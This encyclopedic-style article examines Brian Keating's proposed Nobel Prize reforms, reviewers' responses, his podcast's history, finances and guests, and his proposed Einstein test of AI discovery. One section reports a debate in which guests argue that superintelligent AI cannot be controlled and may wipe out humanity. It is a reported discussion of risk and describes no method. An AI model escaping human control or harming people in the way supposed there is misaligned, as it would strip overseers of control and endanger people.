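### What the rules allow

Nobel's will does not limit a prize to three people or ban posthumous awards. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, a prize can reward one or two works, but no more than three people can share it. The ban on posthumous awards dates from 1974 and exempts only laureates who die after the announcement. The original rules were looser. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an early handbook, explains that everyone who had produced a winning work together shared the prize, and that each awarding body could decide to honor institutions.

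The statutes still let the awarding bodies decide whether institutions can receive their prizes, and the Peace Prize often goes to organizations. The Academy could therefore apparently honor a physics collaboration without changing the rules, but it has preferred not to. The 2013 prize for the Higgs mechanism went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, and to none of the thousands of physicists whose experiments had found the particle. Physics World's *Nobel's three-winner limit does not reflect modern science* quotes the reason later given by Lars Brink, who chaired the physics committee that year: "we don't want 5000 people calling themselves Nobel laureates".

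The practice has not changed since Keating's book. Every physics prize from 2018 to 2025 went to two or three named people. In 2020, for instance, Roger Penrose received half for his theoretical work on black holes, while Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half for observations they made with separate teams.

### The proposed reforms

Keating proposes five reforms. According to Ramin Skibba's review for Undark, they include awards to groups, posthumous awards, prizes in new fields, public announcement of nominees and a preference for "serendipitous" discoveries. Keating has suggested giving half of a large collaboration's prize to its leaders and half to the rest of the team.

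The Breakthrough Prize, a privately funded award, is a precedent for such a division. In 2016 it gave LIGO's three founders $1 million and divided another $2 million equally among more than 1,000 contributors, according to Physics Today's *A busy year of gravitational wave delirium* (2016). The 2017 Nobel was worth about $1.1 million, so half of it would have given 1,000 people about $550 each. The money is a minor difficulty, though, because Brink's objection concerned the title. The Academy could meet that objection by naming the collaboration as the laureate, rather than each member.

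The preference for serendipity is the most original of the reforms, and reviewers liked it least. Keating reasons that experimenters who set out to confirm a prediction are prone to see what they expect, so the prize should not reward confirmation. Leonie Mueck objected in her *Nature Physics* review, *The seduction of a scientist* (2018), that the rule would essentially exclude theorists. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made the same complaint in a review on her blog, Backreaction (2018). Keating replied in a guest post there that theorists could still win once an experiment had verified their prediction, but that the experimenters should not win for merely confirming it.

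This rule answers the complaint about theorists but conflicts with his other proposals. Einstein had predicted gravitational waves a century before LIGO found them, so Drever would have had no claim to a prize under it. Large collaborations usually look for something that theorists have predicted, so few of them would have a prize to divide between leaders and team. Skibba adds that Keating never clearly defines serendipity. Still, this reform bears most directly on BICEP2. Theorists had predicted primordial B modes, so under the rule nobody on the team could have hoped for a Nobel for finding them.

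Hossenfelder also criticized Keating for not asking the Academy what it thought of his ideas. He answered that he had corresponded with a member who "agreed with my proposal", and quoted the message. The member wrote that the Academy had long discussed the points in Keating's *Scientific American* article and welcomed debate, but declined to comment on details. The message shows that the Academy knew of the problems, but it doesn't show that the member agreed with Keating's solutions. In a note added to Keating's post, Hossenfelder wrote that she had put him in touch with the member.

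### Did the prize cause the error?

Reviewers generally enjoyed the memoir. *Science* called it "riveting", as quoted in Porchlight Books' *Losing the Nobel Prize*, and Emily Conover called it "charming and clever" in Science News' *Why the Nobel Prize might need a makeover*. Tushna Commissariat (2018) agreed with Keating in *Physics World* about the limit of three winners, the lack of women and the secrecy. But she doubted that every large collaboration is racing for a Nobel, and pointed out that he writes as if science had no other honors.

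Mueck accepted that groupthink and the desire for fame had misled the team, but called the chapters on reform the weakest part of the book. She thought the Nobel might motivate the top 1 percent of scientists, while the rest worry about tenure and funding. Hossenfelder wrote that she had never met anyone who chose a project in the hope of winning a Nobel, because physicists know how much luck it takes. A reader replied to her review that at least three scientists had told him they had done so.

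Knox came away more aware of how far the fear of losing credit had corrupted the team's process. But he noted that Keating "does not attempt to disentangle" the prize from other social and psychological pressures. This is the main gap in the argument, because being first also brings jobs, grants and a place in the history of the field. The BICEP2 team would have feared being beaten by Planck even if there were no Nobel Prize.

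The dates don't suggest a rush for the prize. The team announced its result more than six weeks after nominations for 2014 had closed. It could have waited until the following January and still qualified for the next prize, and by then Planck's dust measurements were public. LIGO's leaders had at least as much reason to expect a Nobel, but they took five months to check their signal and get a paper through peer review, even though this meant missing a nomination deadline. They had no rival about to publish the same discovery, which suggests that the competition with Planck mattered more than the prize, though the prospect of a Nobel may have made beating Planck more important.

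Hope of a prize also doesn't easily explain Keating's own part, at least by the time of the announcement, when he thought he had already lost his chance at one. Confirmation bias, which he admits to, is a simpler explanation, since a scientist can badly want an idea to be true without expecting a prize for it.

In his review of *Losing the Nobel Prize* (2018), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote that the team could have published its map and said that the signal might be either gravitational waves or dust, leaving Planck to help decide. This would have attracted less attention and meant sharing the credit. The bolder claim carried little professional risk. Woit could find no sign that it had harmed anyone's career, and within the year Jim Simons had approached Keating about a new observatory. Woit found it "peculiar" to blame the Nobel committee.

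The memoir is therefore good evidence that people were thinking about the prize, but much weaker evidence that the prize caused the mistake. Keating's most practical response doesn't depend on the prize. He told Physics Today that the Simons Observatory had set up an advisory board that included competitors, to give impartial advice on major announcements.

### Advice from laureates

*Into the Impossible* draws on Keating's podcast interviews with nine physics laureates: Barry Barish, Sheldon Glashow, Duncan Haldane, John Mather, Roger Penrose, Adam Riess, Rainer Weiss, Carl Wieman and Frank Wilczek. *Focus Like a Nobel Prize Winner*, published on September 9, 2025, draws on interviews with nine more laureates.

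Lioncrest, which published *Into the Impossible*, is an imprint of Scribe Media, a company that charges authors for editing, design and distribution. Authors keep the rights to their books. Norton, by contrast, invests its own money in the books it selects.

Keating often repeats a lesson from Barish. Barish told him that he felt like an impostor even after winning, when he signed the laureates' register in Stockholm and saw Einstein's name in it. Keating takes this to mean that people don't have to wait for self-doubt to disappear before they attempt something hard.

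A well-known problem with taking advice only from winners is that the habits they share may not be why they won. Nine laureates may all be curious and persistent, but so may thousands of scientists who never won. This objection applies less to Barish's lesson than to most, because one successful person with self-doubt is enough to show that self-doubt doesn't rule out success, though not that it helps.

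*Losing the Nobel Prize* contains more useful evidence because it compares winners with someone who had a similar opportunity, although one comparison proves little. Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked on the same radio telescope that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson later used to discover the CMB. Penzias and Wilson won the prize after tracking down every source of error in their measurements, which Ohm had not done.

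The later books are also in some tension with the first. In 2017 Haldane brought his medal to UCSD, and Keating watched people kiss it and pose for photographs with it while they ignored Haldane. The scene reminded Keating of the Israelites worshipping the golden calf, but he also took a selfie with the medal. Four years later, he included Haldane among the nine laureates in a book with "Nobel Prize Winner" in its title.

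Before he wrote the later books, Keating told Physics Today in 2018 that his aim was "not to kill the Nobel Prize but to revive it", and told Astronomy that reform would keep it worthy of aspiration. That view is consistent with admiring laureates and learning from them. But Keating had also complained that prizes for individuals hide the work of large teams, and his later books rely on the same kind of individual fame. For example, *Into the Impossible* features Weiss and Barish, two of the three people the committee chose from a collaboration of more than 1,000.

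## The Into the Impossible podcast and YouTube channel, 2016 to 2026

*Into the Impossible* began as an occasional university podcast, and Keating turned it into his own show around 2020. He interviewed the laureates in his advice books for the podcast. By August 2026, its YouTube channel had 400,000 subscribers. Most guests are scientists or authors, but some viewers object to the time he gives to people whose theories few scientists accept. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular subject, and Keating has his own idea for testing whether a machine can make discoveries in physics.

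### From the Clarke Center to Keating's own show

The podcast started at UCSD's Arthur C. Clarke Center for Human Imagination, which studies imagination and holds public events. Its title comes from the second of the science fiction writer's three laws, that people can find the limits of the possible only by going slightly beyond them, into the impossible. (The center's website credits the third law, but that is the one comparing advanced technology to magic.)

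Keating has given two starting dates for the podcast. His curriculum vitae lists him as host since 2016. But in *Celebrating 500 Episodes!*, recorded on July 4, 2025, he said he had started the podcast five years earlier, during COVID-19. According to the description of *300K SUBSCRIBERS SPECIAL* (January 2025), he had started it "from scratch" five years before.

The early episodes of Into the Impossible account for most of the difference. Keating was then one of several people who appeared on the center's podcast. Bonus episode 15b marked Stephen Hawking's death in March 2018, and in it Erik Viirre, a colleague, told Keating about taking Hawking on a zero-gravity flight. Other episodes dealt with alien contact, the internet and comics about science, and a different interviewer, Stuart Volkow, talked to the founders of a rocket company. Keating is listed in the episode descriptions as the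 center's associate director at first, and as its co-director by episode 24. That episode was about a book published in 2019, so the podcast had produced only about two dozen numbered episodes in three years.

After that, titles beginning "Brian Keating interviews" became common. Keating began releasing episodes much more often in 2020, when he was teaching from home over Zoom and, by his own account, had little else to do. He has since averaged about 100 episodes a year. Apple's page for *Into the Impossible With Brian Keating* now lists Big Bang Productions, not the university center, as the publisher.

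Keating probably began hosting in 2016 and made it his own show in 2020. "From scratch" is an exaggeration, because he kept the title and the feed, which still includes his Clarke Center interviews with the physicist Freeman Dyson and with Carl Wieman, later one of the nine laureates in Keating's first advice book.

### Audience and episode counts

The YouTube channel had about 200,000 subscribers in 2024, 300,000 by the end of January 2025 and 400,000 in August 2026. The last 100,000 took about 19 months, longer than the previous 100,000. In *400K Subscribers Asked Me Anything. The Answers Got Weird*, Keating put the total at more than 500,000, including the audio versions. In late September 2026, the podcast's average rating on Apple was 4.7 out of 5, from 1,055 ratings.

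The number of episodes is harder to determine. Keating celebrated the 500th in July 2025, but episode 15b is 595th in one list of the feed, counting back from the newest entry. Many items in the feed have no episode number, including livestreams, solo talks and Keating's appearances on other people's shows. Only two of the eight most recent entries in late September 2026 had numbers.

The episode numbers have also changed. One copy of *AI Insider CEO* (2026), an interview from April 13, 2026, is labeled #573, and another is labeled #550. An episode from late August was #568, so #573 was probably a mistake. If #550 is right, Keating released about one numbered episode a week between April and August.

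### Format, second channel and money

A typical episode is a conversation of an hour or more, often about the guest's new book. In July 2025, Keating said that he was about to interview his 20th Nobel laureate and that laureates now asked to come on. The physicist Matt Strassler, who went on the show to discuss his book, found the opening sequence "a bit wild" but the discussion serious. He also enjoyed getting questions that no other podcaster had asked him, some of them "out there".

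Keating uses a second YouTube channel, Keating Experiments, for solo explanations of physics, astronomy and AI. He also makes debunking episodes called *Keating's Razors*. In 2025, for example, he planned a video for the second channel about a claim, seen two million times on Twitter, that the CMB comes from early galaxies. He said that the paper behind it had suggested a contribution of at most 1 percent, and that existing CMB measurements probably ruled out even that.

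Keating told viewers in August 2026, "I certainly don't make money on the podcast", and called most of what he produces a hobby. The show does have income from memberships, which cost $0.99 to $19.99 a month on YouTube, with similar terms on Patreon. In July 2025 about 80 people belonged to the cheapest tier, and he said their money went to an editor. The most expensive tier includes a monthly group call, Cosmic Office Hours, partly for people who want a physicist to hear their theories. Keating was getting about seven emails a week from such people. He also offers private consultations at $1,000 for the first hour, doubling for each further hour, and gives that money to a campus food bank.

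The podcast also carries advertising, and at least one sponsor, Abacus AI, sells AI. It sponsored a September 2026 interview with the physicist Carlo Rovelli. Keating gave Rovelli's recent papers to the company's software, asked it for arguments on each side, and used some of the results as questions and animations. He disclosed this at the top of the episode notes, along with a discount link. Since the show brings in money, his remark about money makes sense only as a claim that he doesn't make a profit. The sponsorship also gives him a commercial tie to an industry he regularly discusses.

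### The dispute over guests

The questions Keating answered in August 2026 included a request for "more real science and less Loeb and Weinstein". Avi Loeb is a Harvard astrophysicist who has argued that some objects from outside the solar system may be alien technology. Eric Weinstein is a mathematician and podcaster with an unproven theory of physics called Geometric Unity. Keating has also hosted Stephen Meyer, a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that nature shows evidence of a designer. A reader of Strassler's blog was suspicious of Keating because he had called the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra a "friend of the show".

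Keating replied on Into the Impossible that Loeb and Weinstein are his friends and he enjoys talking to them, though he had not hosted Weinstein for more than a year. He added that he is an experimentalist who likes to expose ideas to scrutiny and evidence, whether they come from religious believers or from atheists such as Richard Dawkins. Friendship explains why he invites people but is no reason for viewers to take their theories seriously. Exposing ideas to scrutiny is a better defense, provided that he does question his guests closely.

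Keating's record of challenging Weinstein is mixed. In July 2025 he said that Weinstein's theory, Geometric Unity, was provisional and that any such theory needs predictions physicists can test this century. But he was harder on the physicist Sean Carroll, a critic of the theory. After Carroll argued with Weinstein on Piers Morgan's program, Keating called Carroll's performance "relatively disgraceful" and said only that Weinstein "didn't do himself so many favors". This gives some support to viewers who think friendship makes Keating less critical.

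He appears to have been tougher on Kevin Knuth, a physicist at the University at Albany who studies reports of unidentified objects. In September 2026 they discussed the "tic-tac" object that US Navy personnel reported near the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* in 2004. Knuth calculates that it accelerated at about 5,400 times the strength of gravity and needed about 1,000 gigawatts, more than ten times the output of all US nuclear plants. He concludes that it was not human technology. According to the episode notes, Keating asked whether the sensors agreed, raised a problem with the radar return that Knuth had not considered, and argued that a number without an error bar is worthless.

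Those objections matter because the power is a calculation from reported distances and times. For an object that starts, crosses a distance d and stops in a time t:

acceleration ∝ d/t²

power ∝ mass × d²/t³

If the true time was twice the reported one, the power falls to an eighth. If the radar had picked up two separate objects, there may have been no maneuver at all. Keating made a related point to his viewers in August, that failing to explain a sighting is not evidence of aliens. But the title of the episode, *The UAP Maneuver That Should Have Exploded*, assumes that the maneuver took place. (UAP, for unidentified anomalous phenomena, is the newer term for UFOs.)

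The notes are also promotional and sometimes unreliable. According to the notes for another September episode, Keating has taught students about dark matter for 50 years, but he finished his bachelor's degree in 1993.

Keating was willing to criticize Roger Penrose, a Nobel laureate and guest he admires, on the recording itself. Penrose proposes that the universe goes through cycles, and he suggested that the BICEP2 signal came from marks left by black holes in the previous cycle. In August 2026, Keating told viewers that the theory was beautiful but had been "falsified" because the signal came from dust. That goes too far, because finding that the signal was dust removed a piece of evidence for the theory but didn't show that the theory is wrong.

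The complaint about "real science" is also misleading about recent episodes. Neither Loeb nor Weinstein was a featured guest in the top eight entries in the feed in late September 2026. Four of them were mainly about conventional physics, including a roughly two-hour conversation about the LZ dark matter detector and why a 3.4σ result there weakened to 2.6σ.

### The AI debate that Keating expected

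On September 1, 2026, Keating released *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, subtitled *I Was The Only Optimist*. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can control an AI far more intelligent than people. Mostaque co-founded Stability AI, which gave away the image generator Stable Diffusion. Keating had expected them to disagree about openness, but both considered the most advanced AI extremely dangerous.

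Yampolskiy wants a worldwide halt to general superintelligence: "We either do it or we die." He thinks narrow systems, trained for tasks such as protein folding, could provide at least 90 percent of the benefits. Mostaque put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50 percent and said he would permanently pause training of the most advanced models if he could. But he doubts a pause can work, because dangerous models now need too little computing power for regulators to stop them all. He would focus on defenses and is building narrow, open systems for work such as medicine and law.

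Keating called himself "much more Pollyannish" than his guests. He compared estimates of AI doom to the Drake equation, a formula for the number of alien civilizations that people often use without calculating the uncertainty. He pointed out that nuclear weapons and genetic engineering had not destroyed civilization, despite decades of fear. Yampolskiy replied that the world had come very close to nuclear war at least twice and had been lucky. This weakens Keating's argument, because only people in a world that survived can look back on its record. Keating was not optimistic about governments, however, and saw "no path to global regulation".

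He takes a similar view of AI elsewhere. In a debate with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, *Godlike AI Is Here!* (2026), he stressed the importance of judgment and bodily experience. In August he wrote that "AI remains a tool built to serve humanity". Yet he asked Yampolskiy and Mostaque what people would owe an AI that could feel pain, and suggested that isolating one might amount to solitary confinement.

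Keating also doubted AI's mathematical ability, recalling the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI could not even reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yampolskiy said that any estimate of that ability would soon be out of date. Eight days later, Keating and Mostaque held a livestream about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI had found a vortex in which this happens, though the livestream notes called this a claimed result.

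OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as written, according to Scientific American, but its method depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, a force that many experts leave out of the problem. On November 20, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The $1 million Navier–Stokes prize will have to wait because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication and then at least two years before the institute considers a solution.

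### The Einstein test

Keating's test for AI in physics is to train a language model only on knowledge from before about 1910 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An ordinary model has already been trained on texts about the theory, so its ability to explain it proves little. Einstein began with what he called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall would feel no weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small region, and then to a theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Keating suspects that the idea depended on having a body and knowing how falling feels. Yampolskiy disagreed, saying that machines don't need to think like people, just as airplanes don't need to fly like birds.

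Keating jokingly calls the idea the "Keating-Hassabis-Einstein test". Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test in 2025, in which the AI would have the knowledge available in 1911. The computer scientist David Harel and four co-authors set out a more detailed Einstein test in May 2026. Experts would choose a historical breakthrough and keep it secret, so that developers couldn't build a system to rediscover that particular theory. The AI would get only the knowledge that came before the breakthrough, but it could ask for the results of any experiment that was possible at the time.

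Keating had been working on his version with a student and colleagues. In August 2026 he said he might have thought of the idea first, a couple of years earlier, but had learned from Yampolskiy that other teams had already built such models. He was a little disappointed, but said this might save him time for the Simons Observatory.

Mostaque described one attempt on Into the Impossible in September. His team had trained a very small model on physics up to 1911. The model started from special relativity, in which the geometry of space and time is fixed, and let that geometry vary. It then derived Einstein's field equations mathematically, without using the equivalence principle. If the result holds up, it counts against Keating's suspicion that discovering general relativity required a bodily sensation. But Mostaque said the team had not finished checking whether later physics had leaked into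 the training data.

The cutoff date is also a problem. Einstein had his happiest thought and published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything written before 1910 could have the principle in its training data. To test whether a machine can produce the idea independently, Keating would need to end the training data before 1907.
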